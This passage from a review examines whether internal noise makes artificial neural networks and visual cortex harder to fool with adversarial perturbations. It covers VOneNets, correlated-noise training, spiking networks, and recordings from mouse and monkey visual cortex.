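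Overlap can protect a network only while its noise is on. Dapello and colleagues' experiment with speech gives better evidence about what a network learns from noise. Their networks had to identify which of 793 words was spoken in the middle of a two-second recording. The first stage was a fixed model of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. It had 211 filters covering 50 Hz to 10 kHz and tracked how the sound's strength in each band changed over time. The researchers added Gaussian noise to its output and passed the result to a ResNet50.

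All the networks, including those without internal noise, learned from speech mixed with background sounds. Any benefit of internal noise was therefore in addition to the benefit of noisy input.

The attacks could change each value of the sound wave by up to 0.001, or 1% of the recording's typical level of 0.1. They averaged eight gradients at each of 32 steps, and averaging more did not make them stronger. Robustness peaked at a noise level of σ = 0.125, slightly less than the average output of the model cochlea, and was lower with more or less noise. At that level, the network was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained one, and it took 18 hours to train instead of 114. The adversarially trained network was also more robust to attacks with an L2 limit. Unlike most image perturbations, successful attacks on speech are often noticeable to people.

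When the noise was switched off after training, the network lost some of its robustness but remained more robust than one trained without noise. Its internal geometry also changed. Its responses to perturbed speech had resembled those of VOneResNet50 but now resembled those of the adversarially trained network. Training with noise therefore seems to have made the later layers limit the effect of perturbations, and the noise itself added further protection.

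This result supports the learning claim in a second sense, hearing, and with a second type of measurement. It does not identify which features of speech the network came to rely on. Dapello and colleagues suggest that the network learned a more human-like representation, but robustness alone cannot establish that.

### How much noise

In the same study, the researchers also varied the noise in a smaller image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a simplified V1 front end. As they increased the noise, accuracy on unaltered images fell, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. More noise masks larger perturbations, but it also makes the clouds for different classes overlap, until the network can no longer distinguish the classes.

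The decline in accuracy under attack occurred only with noise of the same size in every unit. With brain-like noise, whose variance is proportional to each unit's activity, accuracy rose and then levelled off. A silent unit stays silent under such noise, however large the proportion, so the pattern of silent units still carries information about the image.

Brain-like scaling is not essential, however. On ImageNet, VOneResNet50 was only marginally less robust when its noise was replaced with constant Gaussian noise whose standard deviation matched the average activity of the V1 model. This result makes it more likely that constant noise failed in Su and Kempe's V1 network because it was too weak, although they also used much stronger attacks.

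### Correlated noise

In all these networks, each unit's noise was independent of the others'. Correlated noise could be more effective for two reasons. The first is that correlations change the penalty that noise adds to the loss. This penalty is σ²‖∇y‖² for independent noise and ∇yᵀC∇y for noise with covariance matrix C, where ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the noisy units. Training then reduces sensitivity mainly in the directions where the noise is largest, so an experimenter who knows which directions are vulnerable can concentrate the noise there.

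Correlations in the noise also limit how much averaging helps. In the earlier example, a learner could average 100 noisy copies of a faint feature and read the label correctly 98% of the time. If the noise in any two copies has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.05 to 0.165, and the learner is right only 73% of the time. The sturdier feature A, which gives the right answer 93% of the time, is then the better choice.

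Preble and colleagues tested correlated noise with a four-step method:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Show it each training image in its original form and in a modified form, such as blurred or adversarially perturbed, and record how the activity of one layer differs.
3. Calculate the covariance of these differences across the training set.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer, add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer's activity, and retrain the later layers on the original images.

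They compared three kinds of noise with the same average variance per unit. Full-covariance noise keeps the measured variances and correlations, diagonal noise keeps only the variances, and identity noise gives every unit the same amount of independent noise. The six-layer network classified Fashion-MNIST images, which are 28 × 28 pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The table shows results for noise in the second layer. The attacks have a strength of ε = 0.16, which appears to be an L∞ limit and would allow each pixel to change by up to 16% of the range from black to white.

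| Change to the image | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Single-step gradient attack | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square attack (random search, no gradients) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Low contrast | 49% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
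| Random pixel noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The paper reports inconsistent accuracies under AutoPGD. The text gives 55%, 34%, 24% and 0% at ε = 0.166, much higher than the table's figures for a slightly weaker attack. The figures in the text are probably for ε = 0.10, since they are close to those the paper reports elsewhere for that strength. Full-covariance noise gives the highest accuracy in both sets.

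#### How far to trust the results under attack

Preble and colleagues do not report averaging the attack's gradients over the noise, so the white-box results may overstate the robustness of all three noisy networks. They may also overstate the advantage of full-covariance noise, because noise aimed at the directions that affect the output most could also randomize the gradients most.

Full-covariance noise was only four points better than diagonal noise against the Square attack, which uses no gradients. But noise can also disrupt this kind of attack. An attacker who sees only a network's outputs has to try changes and keep those that help, and randomness in the outputs can make a helpful change look harmful. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds noise to hidden layers for this purpose. In its analysis, small noise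 leaves the original network's adversarial images adversarial, so the defence makes them harder to find but doesn't remove them.

The results for blur and rotation do not have this problem, because no attacker is involved. Against motion blur, diagonal and identity noise were useless, so the whole gain of about 34 points came from the correlations. However, the researchers had calculated the covariance from images with the same type and severity of blur, so the noise contained information about the effects of blur even though the network never trained on blurred images.

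#### What transfers

Noise designed for one natural change rarely helped against another. Noise based on motion blur, for instance, offered little protection against rotation. The exceptions were closely related changes, such as different kinds of pixel noise, or snow and increased brightness. This method therefore teaches the network to ignore a particular change rather than making it robust in general.

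Noise designed for one white-box attack worked almost as well against the others. Preble and colleagues found that a covariance calculated from images with random pixel noise, without any attack, also worked. Against AutoPGD at ε = 0.04, the resulting network scored 69%, compared with 72% for the network whose noise came from AutoPGD. At ε = 0.18, it scored 33%, compared with 25% for the AutoPGD-based network.

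To a first approximation, independent pixel noise of variance σ² causes activity differences with covariance σ²JJᵀ, where the matrix J describes how strongly each unit responds to each pixel. Noise with this full covariance therefore resembles image noise that has passed through the early layers. This fits Piper and colleagues' finding that noise is more effective when added before the V1 filters, which make neighbouring units share it.

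Plain image noise should then work about as well, and to some extent it does. Against weak and moderate attacks, image noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 generally protected the network at least as well as full-covariance noise in the second layer. Full-covariance noise did better against strong attacks, and combining it with weaker image noise did better than either alone. Adversarial training did better than full-covariance noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57%.

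Fashion-MNIST is a much easier task than ImageNet, so these results may not carry over to larger networks. The researchers also tested a small vision transformer, a different type of network, on CIFAR-10, and full-covariance noise again beat the alternatives at the best noise level. The best noise variance was four times as high for attacks of 8/255 as for attacks of 4/255.

A brain could not use Preble and colleagues' method directly, because it does not receive matching pairs of clean and modified images. The researchers suggest that evolution and local learning rules, which adjust a connection using only the activity of the neurons it joins, might produce suitable correlations instead.

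### Noise in deeper layers

Preble and colleagues also moved the noise from layer to layer. Noise always worked better in the three convolutional layers, which come first, than in the fully connected layers that follow. Part of this effect may come from the method, because noise in the fifth layer leaves only one layer that can adapt to it.

The benefit of correlated noise also depended on the layer. Under AutoPGD at ε = 0.10, full-covariance noise in the second layer gave an accuracy of 54%, against 37% for diagonal noise and 26% for identity noise. In the first layer, diagonal noise gave 56%, identity noise 50% and full-covariance noise 49%. Independent noise in the first layer was therefore about as effective as full-covariance noise in the second. This would make sense if the layers in between turn independent noise into correlated noise.

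Jumpei Ukita and Kenichi Ohki, neuroscientists at the University of Tokyo, found a stronger advantage for noise in deeper layers, but only against an attack they designed. They generated images that people recognise as, for example, a bird but that the network classifies as a monkey (University of Tokyo, *Brain inspires more robust AI*, 2023). Unlike the perturbations discussed so far, these images did not have to stay close to an original photograph. A longer Japanese announcement from the university (2023) explains that their pixels differ greatly from those of a correctly classified image, but the hidden-layer activity they produce is very similar.

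Noise in the hidden layers restored the correct answer for a far larger share of these images than noise in the input did. This is unsurprising given how the images were constructed, because a small random change in hidden activity can carry a response back across the nearby boundary, whereas pixel noise would have to cover a much greater distance. According to the English announcement, the defence works only against this kind of attack. The announcement also presents adding noise to inner layers as new, but Dapello and colleagues cite a 2017 defence that had already done so.

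### Dropout and top-down feedback

Information in the brain also flows backwards, from later visual areas to earlier ones. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) tested how such feedback interacts with noise. The networks had three convolutional layers and processed each CIFAR-10 image over ten time steps. In half of the networks, the top layer also sent signals back to the first. The noise was dropout, a standard training method that silences randomly chosen units, here half of them at each time step. The researchers trained ten networks for each of the four combinations of feedback and dropout, and all the networks had nearly the same number of parameters.

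Unlike the noise in VOneNets, dropout noise is proportional to the signal. In the usual version, each unit's activity either becomes zero or doubles, so the standard deviation equals the activity. Amplifying the signals therefore does not reduce the noise relative to them, even though all the network's layers continue to learn.

When the researchers added random noise to the test images, feedback made networks without dropout less accurate and those with dropout more accurate. Networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate of the four types on noisy images and under the stronger adversarial attacks. But when the researchers let each network answer as soon as its confidence was high enough, the networks with both were about twice as fast as those with neither and about 10% less accurate.

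To look for an explanation, Greco and colleagues measured how many dimensions the first-layer activity occupied. Without feedback, dropout spread the activity across more dimensions. With both dropout and feedback, the activity occupied fewer dimensions after the feedback signal arrived than before. They concluded that noise stops units from depending too closely on one another and that feedback keeps overall activity stable.

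The adversarial results in this experiment are weak evidence because the researchers computed single-step attacks on a separate, two-layer network, using no knowledge of the networks under test. The results show some resistance to these transferred attacks, but an attacker with full knowledge of the tested networks could do much more damage. The results with random noise are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the value of internal noise depends on the surrounding architecture.

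### A retinal filter without internal noise

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina. Current flows through a gap junction in proportion to the voltage difference between the two cells. The researchers placed a fixed filter based on this process in front of three image classifiers, where it smooths out isolated differences between neighbouring pixels. The filter has no internal noise. The researchers added noise only to the training images, by turning randomly chosen pixels black or white.

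On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet50 with the filter scored 47.5% under a PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03, or about 8/255. Training on noisy images raised its score to 83.1%. The same training raised another classifier's score from 43.6% to 85.0% but hardly changed a third classifier's score.

These figures would exceed those of the best adversarially trained networks, but Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation on the classifier alone and then passed the perturbed image through the filter. The noise-trained ResNet50 did worse under a single-step attack with half the limit (75.7%) than under PGD, which is a sign of a failing attack. When the researchers rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, their attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that the filter probably masks the true gradient.

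They also suggest that the visual system may benefit from the same effect, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker computes gradients from a model of the system, so the system itself does not need to send signals backwards. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that gap junctions, or the noise in the training images, make a network harder to fool.

### Noisy spiking neurons

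Most artificial units output a continuous number, but the units in a spiking network either fire or stay silent, as real neurons do. Each unit adds its inputs to a voltage that leaks away over time, fires when the voltage reaches a threshold, and then resets. According to *MPD-SGR* (2025), researchers seeking to study or improve robustness introduced noisy versions of these networks in 2023 and randomly gated versions in 2024.

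*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability of spiking networks to units whose voltage is close to the firing threshold. A random disturbance with standard deviation σ has a probability of 1 − Φ(d/σ) of changing whether a unit fires, where d is the unit's distance from the threshold. With σ = 0.2, a unit 0.1 from the threshold changes its output 31% of the time, and a unit 0.6 away only about 0.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss for voltages near the threshold. Some important units stay near it anyway, so the researchers also make firing random.

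If a unit without noise is 0.01 below its threshold, a perturbation that raises its voltage by 0.02 is certain to make it fire. If the voltage has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same perturbation raises the probability of firing only from 49.2% to 50.8%. Carandini described the converse effect in cortex, where the threshold turns small voltage fluctuations into highly variable spiking.

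However, noise also makes units further from the threshold respond. Without noise, the perturbation would not make a unit 0.5 below the threshold fire, but with noise it raises the unit's probability of firing from 15.9% to 16.9%. If the voltages of many units are spread evenly around the threshold, the perturbation changes the expected number of spikes by the same amount with or without noise. Noise then spreads this change across more units and makes it harder to distinguish from random spikes.

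Wang and colleagues report that their combined method is more robust than earlier ones under several standard attacks. Such results need particular care in spiking networks, because a spike is all or nothing. Its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so researchers train the network with a smooth substitute. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that an attack using the same substitute as training may be ineffective, and recommends trying several substitutes. The penalty adds to this concern because it moves voltages away from the threshold, where the substitute gradient is largest. This makes units harder to flip, but it also leaves the attacker with less gradient to follow.

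### Amount, place and structure

The clearest result shared by the experiments is that the noise has to be large. The best level for speech was close to the average signal, and so was the constant noise that worked in VOneResNet50. Preble and colleagues obtained their best results against strong attacks with an average variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4, on units whose activity lies between −1 and 1. Less noise worked better against natural changes to images. Against moderate motion blur, a variance of 0.5 gave 70% accuracy and a variance of 2 gave 64%, while under AutoPGD at ε = 0.10 the larger variance was better by ten points.

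Noise works best early in the network, after layers that cannot change and before several that can. The theory of amplification predicts this, and the dropout results are also consistent with the theory. But placing noise early also leaves more layers free to adapt, and these experiments do not separate the two advantages.

The evidence on the noise's correlation structure is narrower. Correlations clearly help against a natural change when they match its effects. Against attacks, they seem to help most when the noise is added after the first layer, where it would otherwise lack the correlations that earlier filtering produces. Confirming this would require repeating Preble and colleagues' comparison using attacks that average over the noise.

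## Recordings of noise in real neurons

Recordings from animals show how closely neural noise resembles the noise that made artificial networks harder to fool. Researchers can also use the recordings to test whether real neurons are hard to fool.

### Where the noise comes from

The mechanism that turns a neuron's voltage into spikes is almost noiseless, as Carandini points out, so most of the variability must come from the neuron's inputs. Some of it starts in the eye. *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes* notes that retinal ganglion cells, the only cells that carry visual signals to the brain, already share some of their noise. In daylight, a decoder that ignores this sharing loses up to 20% of the information it could otherwise extract.

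Variability increases on the way to cortex. *Thalamus exhibits less sensory variability quenching than cortex* found significantly less variability in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with many connections to and from cortex, than in cortical area V4.

Much of the increase comes from changes in gain, which is how strongly a neuron responds to stimuli in general. A model from 2014 treats the spike count as a Poisson process whose average is the product of a drive, set by the stimulus, and a gain that varies between presentations. If the gain has an average of 1 and a variance of s², a neuron with an average count of μ has a variance of

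μ + s²μ².

The first term is Poisson noise. With s² = 0.1, a neuron that averages 4 spikes has a variance of 5.6 instead of 4, and one that averages 100 has a variance of 1,100 instead of 100. In anaesthetised monkeys, the gain fluctuations grow from the thalamus to V1, and from V1 to the later areas V2 and MT. In one V1 neuron, they accounted for about 90% of the variance between repeats. The fluctuations are weaker in awake monkeys, but are still the main source of variability in MT. The original model applied only to spikes counted over a window of fixed length. *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability* (2025) extended it to continuous time and found that the extended model fits recordings from all four areas over short and long periods.

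The standard deviation of the noise from the second term is proportional to the response, so amplifying the signal cannot overcome it. With s² = 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio never exceeds about 3.2. The noise in VOneNets lacks this term, but at their low spike counts the term would add only about 3% to the variance, so the omission matters little within one 25-millisecond window. Real gain fluctuations, however, can last for minutes, so adding up spikes for longer does not average them out.

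Gain noise is a poor defence against adversarial attacks if many neurons share it. *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability* (Lin, Okun and colleagues, 2015) found that two factors largely explain the variability that neurons in visual cortex share: a gain that scales every neuron's drive equally, and an offset that affects some neurons more than others. If every response rises by 20%, the ratios between responses stay the same, and later stages of processing can still use them. An adversarial perturbation changes those ratios, so a shared gain would hardly mask it.

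Some of this variability looks like noise only when the experimenter does not know the animal's state. Denfield, Ecker and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the shared variability in monkey V1 to fluctuating attention, in *Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex*. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* analyses cat neurons, starting from the idea that changes in the overall state of cortex may be the main cause of variability. In mice, running and other behaviour account for about 35% of the variability across the V1 population. Most of this behaviour-related activity lies in directions of population activity that the stimuli do not affect.

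Noise in real neurons increases towards cortex, which seems to conflict with the finding that artificial networks benefit most from noise in their early layers. Preble and colleagues reply that an entire image network may correspond to cortex, and its input to the eye and thalamus.

### Why correlations matter

Suppose 1,000 neurons respond to a stimulus in the same way, each with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

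σ² · [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ], with N = 1,000.

If the noise in 1,000 neurons is independent, their average has 0.1% of one neuron's variance. If the correlation ρ between each pair is 0.1, the average has 10.1%, and a million neurons would still leave 10%. Weak correlations can therefore stop a brain from averaging away its noise, just as they stopped the learner in the earlier example from averaging many copies of a faint feature.

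But correlated noise is not always harmful. Suppose that 500 of the neurons respond more to one stimulus and 500 more to another, and that a later stage subtracts one group's average from the other's. If ρ = 0.1 between all pairs, the subtraction cancels the noise common to both groups. The variance of the difference is then 0.36% of σ², slightly less than the 0.4% for independent noise.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, worked out which correlations cannot be cancelled. Let fᵢ′ be the change in neuron i's average response when the stimulus, such as the orientation of a striped pattern, changes by one degree. The harmful kind of noise, which they call differential correlations, adds a covariance of ε · fᵢ′fⱼ′ between neurons i and j. It shifts every neuron exactly as a small change in the stimulus would, so no later stage can tell the two apart. If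 the neurons would carry information I₀ without this noise, they carry

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

with it. Information here is the inverse of the variance of the best linear estimate of the stimulus. As the number of neurons grows, I₀ grows too, but I never exceeds 1/ε. If the noise is equivalent to the pattern jittering with a standard deviation of 1°, no number of neurons can reveal its orientation more precisely than that.

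Such noise is expected in cortex. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal. Adding more cortical neurons cannot remove the noise that was already in the input.

This kind of noise could also keep a brain from using brittle features, because noise that mimics a change in a faint pattern makes the pattern unreliable however many neurons carry it. Whether cortical noise limits information, and how tightly, therefore matters for the robustness hypothesis. Moreno-Bote and colleagues warn that differential correlations are probably very small and masked by correlations that don't limit information. Measuring pairs of neurons is therefore unlikely to reveal differential correlations, but decoding the activity of a large population can show their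 effect.

### Does noise limit what mouse V1 encodes?

*Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (Rumyantsev, Lecoq et al., 2020) reported such a limit. The researchers built a microscope with 16 laser beams and used a fluorescent calcium indicator to record from more than 1,000 neurons at once in each of five awake mice. The mice saw moving stripes tilted 30° left or right of vertical. The researchers measured how well the neurons' responses distinguished the two patterns with d′, which is the distance between the average responses to each pattern divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the direction between those averages. The square of d′ is proportional to the information in the responses.

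Pairs of neurons had an average noise correlation of only 0.06. In the real data, (d′)² levelled off beyond about 1,000 neurons. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's responses between trials, which destroys the correlations, (d′)² kept rising in proportion to the number of neurons.

Most of the noise was still harmless, because its largest component, about ten times as strong as any other, was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the responses to the two patterns. Weaker components limited how well the responses could distinguish the patterns. The recordings fit two possible explanations. The cortex may keep its noise away from useful signals, or it may have learned to rely on signals where the noise is small, as the theory of training with noise predicts.

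In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons and found much finer discrimination. In their main test, a decoder had to classify stripes as tilted by more or less than 45°. It was correct 75% of the time when the difference was 0.35°, or 0.37° with recordings from higher visual areas. Mice in behavioural experiments need differences almost 100 times as large. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the limit on what mice perceive comes from how later stages use V1's activity, not from noise in V1.

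| | Rumyantsev and colleagues | Stringer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once in each mouse | 1,031 to 2,191 | about 20,000 in the main test |
| Stimuli | Two tilts, 60° apart (12° apart in five other mice) | Any tilt between 43° and 47° |
| Presentations analysed | 217 to 332 of each tilt | About 1,000 per degree |
| Effect of adding neurons | Levels off near 1,000 | Still improving at the largest number |
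| Finest discrimination | ±2.4° for d′ ≈ 1, extrapolated | 0.35° for 75% correct |

The last row uses two different scales. If the decoder's errors are Gaussian, 75% correct at 0.35° corresponds to d′ = 1 for tilts of about ±0.26°, roughly nine times finer than the ±2.4° from Rumyantsev and colleagues. Marius Pachitariu, who worked on the second study, suspects that the earlier recordings had too few neurons, according to an article from the research institute Janelia. But the ±2.4° is already an estimate for an unlimited number of neurons, so either the extrapolation is wrong or the limit depends on the conditions. Rumyantsev and colleagues note that larger stimuli can raise d′, and theirs covered only about 50° of the visual field.

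The same recordings have led to opposite conclusions. Rumyantsev and colleagues analysed public data from Stringer's group and found that d′ levelled off there too. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, found that it does not level off. They measured how each noise component's strength and alignment with the signal changed as they included more neurons. Strong components aligned with the signal, but not closely enough to impose a limit. In one mouse, information grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, so ten times as many neurons would carry about 3.3 times as much. All five mice showed the same pattern. This too is an extrapolation, and Moosavi and colleagues accept that the information available in the retina sets a final limit.

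A third possibility is that information reaches a limit only in very large populations. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* recorded hundreds of neurons in mouse V1 and estimated that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95% of the information about a pattern's direction of movement. There is also some evidence from monkeys. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information for binocular depth discrimination* found pairs of neurons whose shared noise could limit judgements of depth.

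On any of these accounts, the noise in V1 leaves a great deal of fine detail intact, which counts against the idea that noise makes such detail unavailable to the rest of the brain. However, the tilt of a large striped pattern is a simple feature, and none of these studies measured information about the faint patterns in photographs that fool artificial networks.

Noise could also hinder learning without limiting the information that neurons carry. Stringer and colleagues' decoder needed thousands of examples to reach a threshold of 0.35°. With about ten presentations per degree instead of 1,000, its threshold was about 1°. An animal that learns from few examples may never discover that a faint pattern in its neurons' activity is useful.

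### What the variability might be for

Learning from few examples is the subject of the mouse study on which Preble and colleagues' work with correlated noise builds. Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cortical Varibility in Supporting Few-Shot Generalization*, propose that neural noise works like extra training examples. An animal that has seen one dog from the front has to recognise the next one from the side. If its response to the first dog varies in the same ways that responses to different dogs do, it can learn what to ignore. A simplified model, in which the noise and the data are Gaussian, makes three predictions:

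1. The noise covariance should be proportional to the covariance of responses to different members of a category.
2. When an animal has to tell two categories apart, the noise should shrink in the direction that separates them.
3. The noise should shrink in every direction as the animal sees more examples.

Venkatesh and colleagues report all three patterns in mouse visual cortex. In an earlier 2023 paper, they found that weeks of familiarity with a set of images reduced the noise without changing its shape, while switching from passive viewing to an active task reduced it only along the direction relevant to the task. They also added noise with a suitable covariance to the inner layers of an image network, which helped it recognise rotated images.

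The recordings are consistent with the theory, but they do not show that the noise causes better learning, because attention could reduce noise during a task for other reasons. The theory also does not predict robustness to attacks. An adversarial perturbation pushes activity across the boundary between two categories, which is the direction in which noise should be smallest under this theory. Preble and colleagues' noise, however, is largest in the directions that attacks affect most. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which they suggest is a sign that they have not found the ideal shape.

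Another theory, the sampling hypothesis, holds that variability represents uncertainty. Preble and colleagues cite work on it by Gergő Orbán and colleagues. In this theory, each momentary pattern of activity stands for one possible interpretation of the visual input, and more probable interpretations occur proportionally more often. If a blurred animal is a dog with probability 0.7 and a fox with probability 0.3, the activity would match "dog" about 70% of the time. The rest of the brain can then use the spread of responses as a measure of uncertainty. The theory predicts that variability should fall when a clear stimulus appears, and in cortex it does. This is weak evidence for sampling, however, because other models of cortical circuits predict the same fall without it.

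If the sampling hypothesis is right, the independent noise in VOneNets is a poor imitation of the noise in real neurons. It does not reflect how ambiguous the image is, and it varies separately in each unit, whereas the parts of an interpretation have to vary together.

It is also possible that the variability has no use. Pachitariu points out that neurons consume a lot of energy, so meaningless activity would be wasteful, but also that neurons might fire more reliably if experimenters knew the right stimulus for each one.

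### Adversarial perturbations of real neurons

The most direct test is to attack the neurons themselves. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of a monkey, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. Dapello was one of the researchers. Nobody can compute the gradients of a brain, so they attacked a model of it and improved the model as they went:

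1. Fit an adversarially trained ResNet50 to predict the responses at 21 recording sites, each of which picks up several neurons.
2. Use PGD on the model to find perturbations that should raise or lower the response at one site as much as possible.
3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes.
4. Retrain the model on the results and repeat the next day.

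Over the last five days of the six-day experiment, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times. The researchers measured sensitivity as the change in a site's response divided by the standard deviation of its responses to different unaltered images. Neural noise would inflate this measure, because two noisy responses differ even if the perturbation does nothing. So the researchers counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and as negative otherwise, so that random differences tended to cancel.

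The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The gap between the IT sites and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger than measured, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and the attacks on the monkey did not.

The perturbations were small. At an L2 limit of 1, a smaller change than turning one black pixel white, people who compared the original and perturbed images detected the difference 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a limit of about 4, or an average of two to three brightness levels per value, a perturbed image from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as its favourite category. One site, for example, responded as strongly to a perturbed picture of a dog as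 to its preferred objects. At a limit of 10, the sites fired an average of 310 spikes per second in response to the perturbed images, compared with 216 for their favourite categories.

The noise in visual cortex does not make individual IT neurons insensitive to tiny, well-chosen changes. Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that perception seems robust when individual neurons are not. They suggest that perception may be less robust than people think, or that the brain corrects the errors by combining the responses of many neurons.

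In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that there is no paradox. Robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, because the system's robustness depends on how later stages combine their responses. If a decision depends on the average response of 1,000 neurons, changing one neuron's response by its full range moves the average by only a thousandth of that range. To fool the animal, a perturbation would have to shift many neurons' responses together in the direction that changes the decision.

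Their reply assumes that the monkey still recognised the images. Guo and colleagues did not test this, since the monkey only had to keep its eyes still. They also aimed each perturbation at a single site. A stronger test would attack a decoder that infers the category from many sites at once, while the monkey reports what it sees. The experiment therefore does not show whether the brain as a whole is harder to fool than an adversarially trained network.

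Lonnqvist and colleagues also see a problem with comparing networks to brains. If the brain spreads information about categories over a large population of neurons, a recording from a few dozen may miss much of it, and a network could predict the responses of those few dozen well without sharing the population's code. They recommend recording from more neurons and giving more weight to behaviour.

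## Comparisons of noisy networks with visual cortex

Robust networks tend to predict the responses of V1 neurons better than fragile ones. This correlation led to the first VOneNets and is much of the reason to expect a noisy network to resemble a brain. But few of the robust networks in such comparisons are robust because of noise, and the usual measure of resemblance averages out noise.

### The correlation behind VOneNets

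Before building VOneNets, Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet, including three adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. They measured how well each network predicted neural responses in macaque V1 and how accurate it was under the weakest of their white-box attacks. The two measures were correlated (r = 0.85). The adversarially trained networks had the highest V1 scores and were hardly affected by such weak attacks, so they could have produced much of the correlation by themselves, but it was still 0.73 without them.

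The correlation rose to 0.94 when the researchers divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images, so general accuracy at recognising objects does not explain it. With attacks four times as strong, the correlation was 0.82. The ordinary networks differed little in accuracy at that strength, so this figure probably depends more on the three adversarially trained networks.

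Matching V1's average responses is not enough to make a network robust. The V1 front end explained 37.5% of the variance in V1 responses, more than any ordinary network and about as much as the adversarially trained ones. Dapello and colleagues found that VOneNets explain nearly the same share of this variance with or without noise, but without noise they lose most of their robustness and are hardly more robust than an ordinary ResNet50.

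This result is weak evidence about whether noise makes networks more brain-like, because the two scores could hardly have differed. The V1 filters are fixed and the noise averages zero, so noise could affect learning only in the later layers, which correspond to later visual areas.

*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) looked at those later layers. As an animal watches a video, its neural activity traces a path from one pattern to the next, and this path is thought to become straighter at each stage of the visual system. The paths also became straighter from layer to layer in most of the brain-inspired networks in the study. The exception was a VOneNet, whose paths became more curved in its later layers, so on this measure those layers did not become more brain-like. The researchers also tested the VOneNet with the noise set to zero, and concluded that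 a more brain-like front end does not straighten the paths in later layers. Adversarial training did produce straighter paths.

### What predictivity leaves out

Neural predictivity treats noise as measurement error. Experimenters usually average a neuron's responses over repeated presentations of a stimulus, then correct the score for the noise that remains. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the square root of each neuron's reliability, which is the correlation between its responses on different trials. The median reliability was 0.428, at which a raw correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40/√0.428, or 0.61. This correction is reasonable if the aim is to predict a neuron's average response, but a network does not score higher for having noise that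 matches the neuron's.

Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, developed a measure that does take noise into account. Suppose that an image produces a Gaussian cloud of responses in each of two networks, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂. The squared distance between the clouds is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + min over U of ‖Σ₁^½ − Σ₂^½U‖²,

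where U is any rotation or reflection. The first term compares the average responses and the second compares the noise. For a single unit, the second term is just the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A VOneNet unit with an average activity of 0.324 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.57, so its distance from the same unit without noise is 0.57. A measure based on averages would give zero.

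To compare whole networks, Duong and colleagues rotate one network's responses to match the other's as closely as possible, then average the squared distance over many images. They tested the method on 99 artificial examples with the same average responses but different amounts and correlations of noise. Standard similarity measures could not distinguish the examples, but their method recovered how the examples were related.

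They also applied the measure to recordings from mouse V1. When the mice saw striped patterns, but not natural scenes, recording sessions differed more in their noise than in their average responses. By this measure, responses to stripes resembled those of untrained networks, and responses to natural scenes resembled those of trained ones.

Adding the right noise to a network would be enough to improve its score on such a measure. To test whether the network had learned anything brain-like, an experimenter would have to compare the noise that reaches its later, trained layers with the noise in later visual areas.

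Predictivity is also a lenient test, because the regression can combine many units to fit each neuron's responses. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) varied how many units the regression could use. A network with random weights predicted V1 nearly as well as a trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units.

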